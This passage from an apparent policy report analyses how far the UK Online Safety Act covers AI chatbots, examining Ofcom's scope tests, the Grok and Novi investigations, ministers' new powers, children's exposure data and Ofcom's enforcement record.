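Supporters of a frontier law disagree about who should enforce it. Britain already has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but the Tony Blair Institute opposes making it a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* also recommends that it remain a scientific body, with more independence from ministers. The paper leaves open whether a new or existing regulator should enforce the law.

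*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, suggested that the US industry and administration could soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Such a body could hire experts quickly and pay them well. But it would be funded by the companies it was supposed to restrain, so the worry about capture would apply especially strongly.

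## Does a duty written for one product reach the next? Chatbots in the UK

Chatbots are the best British test so far of whether a broad duty can cover new products without new legislation. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months before the Online Safety Act became law, and by 2026 most British children were using chatbots. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes Ofcom's August and September survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17. Of those who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age range for that figure as 11 to 17, and the share of adults as 64%. More than a third of the children who used chatbots used them daily.

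Most children use chatbots for ordinary things, and 53% of the child users had asked for help with schoolwork. But 9% had used one for company or someone to talk to, which is about 7% of all children who go online. The true share who treat a chatbot as a companion may be higher, since a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of it as company. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are* used a different question in a 2025 survey of 1,000 British children, and 35% of those who used chatbots said that talking to one was like talking to a friend. These figures show how many children depend on whatever protection the law provides, which varies with how their particular chatbot works, but they don't show that chatbots harmed anyone.

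### Ofcom's three questions

Ofcom decides whether the Act covers a chatbot by asking three questions:

1. Can users share content with other users?
2. Does the service search more than one website or database?
3. Can it produce pornography?

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content, searches the web or can produce pornography. If it does either of the first two, the company must assess risks, tackle illegal content and protect children. If only the third applies, the company must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from the pornography, but has no duty under the Act to deal with, say, messages that encourage suicide.

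The duty to check ages for pornography is also narrow. It applies to images, video and audio, as a note in Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains, so a companion that writes explicit messages but cannot produce any of these is not covered. A company can also take its chatbot out of this part of the Act by preventing it from producing pornography. Ofcom's guidance suggests keyword blockers for this purpose, according to lawyers at Covington on their blog Inside Global Tech. This is a good result for pornography, but it leaves the company with no duty over the chatbot's other output.

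The Act can also cover a company without covering much of what its chatbot produces. In an update on 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the duties on illegal content and on children apply to AI-generated material only if users share it with each other or come across it through search results. If a companion app adds a group chat, the company must assess its risks and moderate the group, but the Act still does not regulate the app's private messages to a teenager.

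### Four products

Applying the questions to four kinds of product gives uneven results.

| Product | Can users share content? | Does it search several sites? | Can it produce pornography? | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot in a group chat | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes, to what the group can see |
| Assistant with live web search | Sometimes | Yes | Usually not | Yes, to search results |
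| Standalone companion chatbot | No | No | Sometimes | Only if it can produce pornographic images, video or audio |
| Agent that acts for its user | Rarely | Often | Usually not | To some of what it does |

The group chat is the easiest case, because every member can see the bot's messages. Ofcom treats a service the same way if it lets people build chatbots and publish them for others to use, and anything those chatbots generate counts as user-generated content. Oddly, this means that if a girl talks privately to a character that another user created, the Act covers the character's replies, but it would not cover them if the company's own staff had created the same character and the service had no sharing, search or pornography.

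Ofcom's example of an assistant with live web search is a tool that answers a health question with results from medical websites and patient forums. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* counts ChatGPT among the AI search chatbots. But these assistants answer many questions without searching. A boy who asks how to lose weight quickly may get regulated search results one time and an unregulated answer from the model the next, and he may not notice the difference.

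Standalone chatbots are the clearest gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Winston Taylor, discusses Replika, an app that offers users an AI girlfriend. It compares Replika to a game in which players never meet, because no other user can encounter what the app generates.

The questions are hardest to apply to agents. Suppose a man tells an agent to find him a flat, write to landlords and pay a deposit. The agent could count as a search service because it looks through several lettings sites. If it posts a message on a forum, the message counts as the man's own, because the Act attributes content made with an automated tool to the user. The forum then has duties over the message, but the agent's provider does not. The Act does not apply to the payment, which is neither shared content nor a search result. The provider might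 have to protect the man from illegal search results, but would have no duty under the Act to stop the agent from helping him defraud the landlord.

### From an open letter to "case by case"

Ofcom first explained its reading in its open letter of 8 November 2024. Two cases prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had created "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British girls who had died. The letter told companies which kinds of chatbot the Act covered and urged them to prepare for its duties, which were not yet in force.

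The letter gave no example of a chatbot that the Act left out, and some readers took the Act to cover nearly all of them. *Generative AI and chatbots*, a note to clients from the law firm Wiggin, concluded that the letter left "no room for doubt" that generative AI systems and chatbot tools were in scope. That reading was too broad, because the letter attached a condition to each kind of chatbot it described. Parents and small developers were unlikely to read the letter more accurately than specialist lawyers did.

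Ofcom was more candid a year later, when Bunting acknowledged that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupied a grey area, as Figueiredo (2025) reported in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*. The Molly Rose Foundation was harsher that year, calling Ofcom's approach "muddled and confused" in The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns*.

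Regulators often judge case by case whether a company has done enough, and the idea of a proportionate measure depends on this. Case-by-case judgment is harder to defend when deciding whether the law applies at all, because a company has to know it is covered before it can begin a risk assessment, and a user has to know before she complains to Ofcom. Some of the uncertainty was unavoidable, though, because companies kept adding web search and sharing to their products, and either feature could change whether the law applied.

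The government began to respond on 3 December 2025, when the technology secretary told MPs that it was examining how chatbots interact with the Act, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). On 18 December, thirteen months after its letter, Ofcom published the explainer that listed the chatbots outside the Act. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament.

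### Grok and Novi

Within three weeks Ofcom had to apply these distinctions to a scandal. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through an account on Musk's social network, X, or as a separate service. In early January 2026, reports spread that people were using the account on X to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the case open.

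Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. X has a duty to take proportionate measures against illegal content that its users might encounter, including any illegal images the Grok account posts there. The standalone service sends an image only to the person who asked for it, so the image isn't shared with other users. It isn't a search result either, because Grok generated it without searching the web. The duties on illegal content therefore do not apply, even if the image is illegal.

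That left the age-check rules, under which Ofcom was considering in February whether to investigate xAI. They would have been a poor substitute, because age checks may stop a 14-year-old from using a pornographic image generator but do nothing to stop an adult from using one to make a naked picture of a colleague. From 6 February 2026 that adult would have committed a crime by making the picture or asking for it, but the Online Safety Act still gave the company that supplied the tool no duty to prevent this.

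The X investigation has produced no provisional notice of contravention in the eleven months since it began. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content in a 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had learned that some accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X in certain circumstances, a fault unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about X's duties to protect children without making any finding. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. The Information Commissioner and the European Commission have opened their own investigations.

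Three days after it opened the X case, Ofcom began investigating Novi, which runs an AI companion site called Joi.com. The site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025 and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to Ofcom (2026). The investigation's legal basis is much narrower than the risks of AI companionship. *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) concerns whether the site used adequate age checks to keep children from pornography, and whether the company assessed if children could access the site and kept a record. Novi could satisfy Ofcom on both points without changing how its characters form relationships with adults. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) had noted this limit and recommended that the government's AI Security Institute consider whether social and romantic companions also need age restrictions.

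### The power to extend the Act

Ministers had by then decided to change the law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. It created criminal offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The offences apply to companies as well as individuals, but cover only those tools. Section 248 is the general remedy, because it lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, without a new Act of Parliament, if both Houses approve.

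The power applies to any internet service that can generate AI content, even if little of its content is AI-generated. Ministers may give these services the existing duties to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content, or similar duties, and may give Ofcom powers to investigate and fine them. Ministers can exempt some kinds of AI service. They can also impose stricter duties than the Act imposes on social media. For example, a duty that covers only priority illegal content on social media could cover all illegal content on AI services.

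Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* highlighted the phrase "any provision", since ministers may amend almost any part of the Act. This is a lot of power over a statute Parliament spent years debating, because the two Houses can approve or reject regulations but cannot amend them. The main safeguard is that ministers may use the power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI to commit or assist priority offences.

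That safeguard also leaves a large gap, because the list of duties that ministers can extend does not include those in section 12, which protect children from harmful but legal material. If a 13-year-old asked a standalone chatbot for a starvation diet and got one, the new regulations would probably give the provider no duty to protect her from it unless the reply were illegal. A social network would have that duty if another user posted the same diet. The government has presented its plans as protection for children and families. They would protect children from illegal content, but the Act requires much more of social networks.

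The Crime and Policing Act required ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they had already laid draft regulations. On 8 December they opened a consultation that closes on 26 January 2027. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) promises regulations in 2027 and acknowledges that two chatbots "that pose a similar risk can have different protections". According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government has decided to close this gap and is asking how, and it proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The plans also cover generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists coding tools.

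Even on this timetable, the regulations will come more than two years after Ofcom's letter and more than four years after ChatGPT's release. Companies may then have to wait for Ofcom to write a code or guidance, which the power allows but does not require. If ministers make the new duties depend on a code, as Parliament did in 2023, there could be another long delay.

### Did the Act already cover more chatbots?

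Some of this delay would have been unnecessary if Ofcom could have read the Act more widely. Winston Taylor sets out several arguments that it could.

One argument rests on section 55, which treats content as the user's own if she generates it with an automated tool that she has "applied". The firm thinks it does not matter who controls the tool, so the section would seem to cover a person who uses someone else's chatbot to post for her. Standalone chatbots are still not covered, because another user must be able to encounter the content. But the argument could matter a great deal on social networks, and perhaps in the Grok case. Winston Taylor also argues that content from accounts the provider controls is not user-generated, so X might claim that it controls the Grok account and that Grok's images fall outside X's duties. Ofcom could answer that the users who typed the requests had applied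 Grok as a tool, or that users then shared the images themselves. Without a provisional notice, nobody outside the case can be sure which argument Ofcom will use.

Sharing can bring more chatbots under the Act. A service is user-to-user if other users may encounter a person's content, even if that person did not intend it or no one actually sees it. Meta's AI assistant probably met this definition when Meta made some people's conversations with it public. Ofcom comes close to this position in its letter, where it counts any chatbot that lets people share its output with other users. On that reading, a "share this conversation" button could bring a general-purpose assistant under the Act, but the content duties would apply only to the conversations people shared.

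Web search might bring most of the leading assistants under the Act, and Ofcom largely accepts this. The Act is less clear about assistants that use another company's search engine. Winston Taylor asks whether such an assistant provides a search service or is merely a customer of one. A court might well decide that it provides one, because the definition depends on whether the service lets users search more than one website. A user who gets live results from twenty websites has done that, even if another company owns the index.

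Another problem could weaken the duties even for chatbots that the Act covers. Content is illegal only if it amounts to an offence, and many offences require a state of mind. For example, encouraging suicide is a crime only if the person intends to encourage it, and a chatbot may have no intention in the legal sense. Under the Act, content from a bot can amount to an offence, but Winston Taylor reads this as covering only the conduct, not the mental element. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot's messages were harmful but not illegal. Section 216A, which the 2026 Act inserted, lets ministers amend the provision on bots, so they could settle this point in the new regulations.

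These arguments support covering more of the general-purpose assistants, but not a companion chatbot that talks to one person, has no web search and has no way to share its output. To cover such a chatbot, Ofcom would have to treat the company's own software as "another user", and any company it fined would have strong grounds for appeal. So the charities' complaint that Ofcom reads the Act too narrowly is weaker here than on the codes. Ofcom can fairly be criticised for taking thirteen months to state plainly which chatbots were outside the Act, but it could hardly have closed the gap itself.

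### A broad duty with a narrow scope

A law can impose a broad duty on a narrow set of companies. Section 10 of the Online Safety Act requires proportionate measures, and a chatbot company could meet that requirement by testing its model before release, blocking illegal images or interrupting a conversation about suicide. This duty is what Louis Kaplow calls a standard, and its wording needed no updating for chatbots. But the definitions of which companies it covers are rules, and they needed updating because Parliament wrote them around people who post things for others to see or search for things others have published.

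The government's remedy supports this diagnosis. Ministers plan to extend duties like those in sections 9 and 10 to AI services, which suggests they consider the duties themselves suitable. The 1974 workplace Act, which covers employers whatever they make, has largely avoided the problem.

Defenders of broad duties can therefore say that chatbots do not refute their case, but a law promised to be future-proof has to define who owes the duty as carefully as the duty itself. Woods and Perrin designed their original duty for social networks, so it would probably have missed standalone chatbots too, even though its wording about harm "arising from" a service's operation would have suited chatbots well.

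The duties also fit chatbots imperfectly. They include minimising the time that illegal content stays up, and Ofcom's letter to companies recommended takedown and complaints systems. Removing a message from a private conversation achieves little once a child has read it, and Winston Taylor considers such measures almost certainly insufficient for chatbots. Some of the harm people worry about may not lie in any single message. Children of the Digital Age, discussing a paper on AI companions that Ofcom published in November 2026, gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Every reply may be harmless, yet the child may gradually stop talking to the friends. A duty to find and remove illegal content would not help that child, however broad ministers made its scope.

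Widening the scope also has drawbacks. A definition that includes any service able to generate AI content will include customer-service bots, small companies' writing tools and hobbyists' projects, most of which pose little risk. The administrator of a football forum struggled with Ofcom's guidance, and the developer of a recipe chatbot could too. Ministers can reduce this burden by exempting kinds of service, but they would then be drawing new boundaries in advance, and products would change around those as well. Unlike Parliament in 2023, they could redraw the boundaries by regulations, which is much faster than passing another Act.

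### Australia's wider definition

Australia reached companion chatbots sooner because it started from the opposite combination. Its Online Safety Act 2021 has a residual category, the "designated internet service", for services that give people access to material online and do not fall into another category, such as social media. It covers most websites, as well as a chatbot that talks to one person. Under the Act, industry bodies draft codes for each part of the industry, and the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, decides whether to register them.

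In September 2025 the Commissioner registered codes that cover AI companions, which took effect in March 2026. Companies must keep children out of chatbot conversations that are sexually explicit or that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, including by checking ages where a product allows such material. In October 2025 the Commissioner also used her existing powers to demand that four companion companies, including Character.AI, explain how they protected children. Australia had no general duty of care at the time, although its government had promised one.

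So Australia's specific obligations covered a product that Britain's broad duty missed, because Australia's rules had a wider scope. They also apply to some legal material that is harmful to children, which Britain's new power seems unable to cover. But the Australian codes are still based on lists of kinds of content, so a companion chatbot that avoids sex, self-harm and eating disorders could comply and still encourage a lonely child to spend five hours a day with it. A general duty might deal with that, if the regulator were willing to apply it to harm that no single message causes.

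## Have the codes made services safer, and how fast?

The Online Safety Act misses many chatbots, but it plainly covers social networks, and Ofcom's children's code has applied to them since 25 July 2025. Ofcom has found little sign so far that the code has reduced children's exposure to harmful material. Its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published on 22 October 2026, is the first of a series that the Act requires at least every three years. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the share of children who encountered such content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the duties. Ofcom also found no new evidence of a change in how severely the content affected them.

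William (2026), in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, reported this as a finding about how many children suffer harm. But Ofcom measures how many children come across harmful material, whether or not it hurts them.

### What Ofcom asked children

For *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), published in May, Ofcom measured exposure to harmful content by surveying children in March and April 2025, before the children's duties took effect, and again that November and December, about four months after. The Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* gives the sample as 6,529 children aged 8 to 17. Ofcom asked only those aged 11 and over about harmful content.

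It asked whether they had seen anything in the past four weeks that they considered inappropriate and that upset, scared or unsettled them. It also gave them about 20 descriptions of harmful content and asked which kinds they had seen.

| Children aged 11 to 17, over four weeks | Before the duties | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw something upsetting (no list) | 29% | 24% |
| Saw at least one kind of harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
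| Saw at least one of the most harmful kinds | 30% | 31% |
| Saw bullying content | 58% | 62% |

The most harmful kinds of content are those the Act requires services to keep from children of any age, such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. Ofcom treats the small rises in the second and third rows as no change, but the rise in bullying content as significant.

The fall in the first row is the most favourable result for Ofcom, which suggests that children may be seeing less of the most extreme material. But the share who recognised the most harmful kinds of material from the list did not fall, so children may instead have grown used to what they see.

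The survey also counts how many children were exposed, not how many posts each child saw, so its figures can stay the same even when children see far fewer harmful posts. A girl who saw forty posts about self-harm in March and two in November would count as one exposed child both times.

The survey also cannot show what the codes caused, because Ofcom has no comparison group of similar British children whom the duties did not protect. Without the duties, exposure might have risen to 80%, or stayed at 70%. Publicity about the new law could also have made children quicker to recognise harmful content.

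### Evidence from outside Ofcom

Independent surveys broadly agree with Ofcom. Internet Matters' *Children’s Wellbeing in a Digital World Year Five Index Report 2026* (2026), written a year after the duties began, found some evidence of positive change, but also found that children still encountered harm on the services they use. Its chapter on online harm is headed "No significant shift". The main weakness of these surveys, like Ofcom's, is that they rely on what families remember and have no comparison group.

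The platforms could supply better evidence, because they know what their systems showed to whom, but their own risk assessments look doubtful. Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that by December 2025 no service had rated itself as high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. Ofcom asked eleven platforms to revisit their risk assessments, according to Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025). The foundation, which had published its own research on children's exposure to such content that year, still called Ofcom "unable or unwilling to grasp the threat posed by suicide offences".

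### Where companies did change

Age checks spread quickly. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the share of children with social media profiles who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Among those, the share who had faced a stronger check than typing in a date of birth rose from 25% to 43%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all children with profiles who had faced a stronger check rose from about 10% to about 22%. The true share could be higher, since some services infer age from behaviour without the child noticing.

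Only 5% of children told Ofcom they had got around an age check, although 16% thought they could. A quarter had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, but many people use VPNs for reasons other than avoiding age checks.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* describes "a generational shift towards a more age-aware internet", but its findings are early, mostly from the first six months, and it does not give a verdict on whether age checks are effective. The law firm RPC's *Online Safety: Age Assurance, one year on* is more sceptical, concluding from Ofcom's findings that the checks will not significantly reduce harm to children.

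Pornography sites have probably changed most, but even there, having an age check may not keep children out. Ofcom also tracks children's visits to these sites through software on their devices. Ofcom's *Children’s passive online measurement pornography services report* explains that sites put the check in different places, so a recorded visit doesn't show whether the child got past it. On xHamster, for example, the check appeared in the video itself until January 2026. The software may also miss children who use VPNs. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether the checks used by Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, meet the duty (Ofcom, 2026).

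Social networks have done much less to enforce their own minimum ages. Ofcom found that 90% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more, although some may have used YouTube through a supervised account, which YouTube's rules allow. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) criticises social media companies for failing to enforce these limits properly.

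Complaints systems also improved, at least in form. Among children who reported harmful content, the share who heard that the service would look into it rose from 13% to 27%. Yet the share who said the service took the content down fell from 41% to 27%, according to the Lisbon Council. Only 12% of children who saw harmful content reported it, so these figures rest on fairly few answers. They still illustrate how a company can follow a recommended process more closely without making its users safer.

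### Why exposure has barely moved

Many campaigners would say that the codes require too little, and the age checks give this view some support. Ofcom asked for a definite, visible measure, and many companies introduced it. Children and parents told Ofcom that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling affected how long they spent online, but it has asked companies to do much less about these.

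This explanation fits personal feeds less well. They remained the most common route to harmful content, with 35% of children naming them after the duties began, compared with 37% before. The children's code already has measures on recommendation algorithms, so either the platforms are not applying them well or the measures do not work. In March 2026 Ofcom publicly demanded safer feeds from the platforms that children use most. STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'* reports that by May TikTok and YouTube had committed to no significant changes, saying their feeds were already safe. Ofcom then asked Meta, TikTok and YouTube for more detail on how they keep harmful content away from children. This looks like a dispute about compliance at least as much as about the wording of the code.

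Differences between platforms also suggest that company decisions matter. Of the children who recalled the most harmful kinds of content, 42% had seen it on TikTok, up from 35%, while YouTube's share fell from 32% to 25% and Facebook's from 30% to 23%. All three were subject to the same code, so a weak code alone would not explain why TikTok's share rose while the others fell. Part of the difference may reflect where children spend their time.

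Woods gives a different reason for caution, that it is too early to judge. She told the Lords committee on 3 November 2026 that the codes arrived late and that enforcement was only just beginning. Some protections are new. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) notes that Snapchat began introducing its anti-grooming measures for children only in November. The latest additions to the codes are not yet in force. But this argument is weaker for feeds, because platforms adjust their ranking systems constantly and nine months is long enough for a determined company to show some results.

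Wright suggested to the same committee that harms may be multiplying as fast as protection improves, so that "standing still does not necessarily mean we are failing". The rise in bullying content is consistent with this, as is the rise from 14% to 21% in children who met harmful content in someone's comments. Children's large-scale uptake of chatbots cannot explain the flat figures, because Ofcom's before-and-after comparison covers only user-to-user services. If chatbots are adding new harms, the survey mostly misses them.

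Wright's explanation would fit almost any disappointing result. To test it, Ofcom would need to know how much harmful material people were posting, and how much of it the platforms kept from children, before and after the duties took effect. It could also compare Britain with similar countries, as Spence did for workplace deaths. Until somebody does this, Wright's explanation is possible but has little direct support.

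Later data may not settle the question either. The planned ban on social media for under-16s is due to start in spring 2027. If exposure falls after that, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall came from the codes rather than the ban.

### From Royal Assent to full operation

Woodhouse expects the Act to be fully implemented by mid-2027, which would be nearly four years after it became law.

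| Stage | Date | Months after Royal Assent |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Assent | 26 October 2023 | 0 |
| Duties on illegal content apply | March 2025 | 17 |
| Duties on children apply | 25 July 2025 | 21 |
| Duty to report child abuse material to the National Crime Agency applies | 7 April 2026 | 29 |
| Ofcom publishes the register of categorised services | July 2026 | 33 |
| Latest additions to the codes expected in force | February 2027 | 40 |
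| Full implementation expected | Mid-2027 | About 44 |

AI developers work to a much shorter cycle. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4 when the Act received Royal Assent. In the 21 months before the children's duties took effect, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, roughly one major model every five months. It released GPT-5 thirteen days after the duties took effect and has since replaced it. At this rate, OpenAI would release about four major models in the twenty months that the latest additions to the codes will probably take to go from proposal to force.

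This matters more for some measures than others. A recommendation to compare images with a database of known abuse material doesn't depend on which model is newest, but one that specified how to test a chatbot for dangerous advice might well be out of date before it took effect, because a new model could fail in ways the old one did not.

The broad duties apply to new risks sooner than the codes do. Switching a chatbot covered by the Act to a much more capable model could well count as a significant change, and the company must reassess its risks before making such a change. Ofcom's supervision teams, which deal with companies before any formal investigation, can also press for changes without a new code. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reports that the teams' work led two sites hosting violent content to add age checks and seven other risky sites to block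 British users. But Ofcom oversees far too many services to give most of them this much attention.

### The Information Commissioner's code

Britain has another code for protecting children online, which relies on broader standards. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, to write it. Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights Foundation, had proposed the amendment that added this requirement. The code has fifteen standards. One makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in designing a service. Another requires high-privacy settings by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. As in *Edwards*, the company has to justify the less protective choice. Courts and the Commissioner must take the code into account, but following it does not give a company a safe harbour.

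Broad drafting did not mean companies had to conform to this code sooner. It came into force in September 2020 and companies had a year to adapt, so they did not have to conform until 39 months after the 2018 Act became law. Ofcom's more detailed children's code reached the same point in 21 months.

Its effects on design look more impressive. For *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner, counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat made to protect children between 2017 and 2024. He did the study for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that the 5Rights Foundation runs with the London School of Economics. In its summary of the study, 5Rights named private accounts by default, changes to recommendation systems and limits on targeted advertising as the most significant. Wood concluded that regulation,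 especially the Commissioner's code, had driven a number of the changes.

Companies made these changes without a list of measures, which is evidence against the fear that they will do only what a code spells out. But both the author and the centre had ties to the code, and the companies were also responding to EU law and the coming Online Safety Act. Counting changes also gives a trivial new help page the same weight as making millions of accounts private.

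In a follow-up, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), Wood found 108 changes across 70 platforms, including AI chatbots and games, between 2024 and 2026. This total is not comparable with the earlier one because it covers far more companies over a much shorter period. Only five platforms responded to Wood's requests for information, so most of the evidence came from public sources such as press releases and company blogs.

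LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have moved away from protection by default and towards tools such as parental controls, which work only if somebody turns them on. This may be because a company can make children's accounts private by default only once, and the four had already made many of the easier changes. That seems a simpler explanation than Ofcom's list-like codes, although the shift happened as the codes took effect. Tools also affect the companies' services less, because most users leave the settings alone.

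Neither study establishes that children became safer. According to Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, the most important difference between the two is that the later study focused on outcomes instead of the number of changes. On outcomes, Wood found significant evidence that risks persisted despite the new measures, much as Ofcom did.

One advantage of the Commissioner's code is that it can cover new products without amendment, as it did standalone companion chatbots. It applies to most online services that handle personal data and that children are likely to use, even if users cannot share content with each other. But its standards concern how a service uses children's data, so they give the Commissioner only indirect control over what a chatbot tells a child.

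## Whom the regulator pursues, and whether its penalties work

A company deciding how much to spend on safety has to consider which breaches Ofcom is likely to pursue, as well as what the Online Safety Act requires. Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies, according to its *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026). Sir Ian Cheshire, the regulator's chair, told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October 2026 that online safety had added 450 people to Ofcom's staff. That is more than 220 companies for each person, and many of them write codes or do research.

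Ofcom's enforcement priorities, its choice of which breaches and companies to pursue first, can narrow a broad duty without any change to its wording. Suppose one website saves £1 million by not checking ages for pornography, and another saves £1 million by ignoring a feed that shows teenagers posts about self-harm. Either could face a £5 million fine. If Ofcom pursues half of the sites without age checks but only one in a hundred of the dangerous feeds, the expected fine is £2.5 million for the first company and £50,000 for the second. Both are breaking the law, but only the first has a financial reason to stop.

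### Small sites first

Ofcom began its enforcement with pornography, opening its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) in January 2025, two months before the illegal content duties took effect. The programme at first focused on sites that publish their own pornography. Age checks are easy to inspect, whereas proving that a recommendation system endangers children takes internal data and expert analysis.

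Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, wrote to the Lords committee on 6 October 2026 that much of the early enforcement had focused on smaller services that pose specific risks. The vast majority of those services are based overseas. This focus was defensible, because some small sites are very dangerous and age checks are the clearest change the Act has produced. But it gave large platforms little reason to fear a fine for a badly designed product.

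Ofcom moves quickly when it has a specific measure to enforce. Its measure on hash matching for intimate images came into force on 30 September 2026. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high risk by 26 October. Several were adopting a shared hash-matching system, several others had blocked British users, and Ofcom had opened investigations into two adult services. Its Grok investigation, which depends on broader duties, has been open since January 2026 without a decision, although X is also a much better-funded opponent.

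The pornography cases are becoming harder too, because Ofcom now has to judge how well an age check works, not only whether a site has one. Since May 2026 Pornhub has relied on age signals from Apple, and Ofcom suspects that Pornhub's owner, Aylo, did not look closely enough at whether they work.

Some cases end without a formal investigation. In April 2026 Ofcom told the file-sharing company Mega that it had concerns about how one of Mega's services assessed and reduced the risk of child abuse images. Mega redid the assessment and installed hash matching, and Ofcom dropped the matter by September. Resolving a case this way depends on the company responding. Howse (2026) reports that Ofcom sent warning letters to three sites that hosted harmful content and had failed to engage with the regulator.

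### Fines that few companies have paid

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. The adult company First Time Videos paid £80,000 of this, so the other must have paid £55,000. Some of the remaining nine may still have had time to pay, because the Act gives companies at least 28 days.

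Ofcom can fine a company more than once, which helps explain why there are many more fines than fined providers. In September it fined the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for lacking proper age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a request for information on time. None of the 31 fines appears to have gone to a major platform. The largest up to the summer of 2026 was £1.4 million, against the pornography company 8579 LLC, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026).

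Collecting a fine is fairly simple if the company has property in Britain. Ofcom asks a court to confirm the debt, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the property. If the company has none, Ofcom must work out who runs it and where its assets are, often with help from foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists. It then needs a court in that country to recognise the British judgment. Griffiths wrote that some companies had deliberately made this difficult, for instance by incorporating where the public register reveals little. Fines are also hard to enforce in the United States, because most states have adopted uniform laws on foreign judgments that exclude them.

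Even an unpaid fine may change what a company does. Xgroovy introduced age checks at about the time Ofcom (2026) announced its fine, and later blocked British users, as First Time Videos has also done. Blocking protects most British children from those sites, though it cuts adults off from legal material. But a site with few British customers loses little by blocking them, and a fine it never pays adds almost no pressure to comply. Other companies can see that most fines have gone unpaid.

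### Asking a court to cut off a site

Ofcom can also ask a court for "business disruption measures" under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A service restriction order (section 144) requires companies that support a site, such as payment firms and advertisers, to stop dealing with it. If that has not prevented significant harm, or probably would not, the court can make an access restriction order (section 146), which can require internet providers to block the site. Sections 145 and 147 provide interim versions for urgent cases. Ofcom does not appear to have obtained any of these orders so far.

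The first service Ofcom investigated under the Online Safety Act, in 2025, was a suicide forum that campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. Ofcom found guides to methods of suicide on the forum, some of which the provider had pinned or reposted. The forum said it had blocked British users, but registered members could still log in. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and prepared to go to court.

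The forum then closed that route, which left Ofcom without grounds for a court order because the Act requires a continuing breach. Failing to pay the fine, due on 12 June, did not count as one. Ofcom also considered a conditional order that would take effect if the forum removed its block, but found that the Act did not provide for one.

For most people in Britain, the forum is now about as hard to reach as it would be under a court order, since a VPN can get around either kind of block. But the forum's provider controls the current block and can lift it at any time. If it did, Ofcom would have to show a new breach before a court could act, while vulnerable people used the site.

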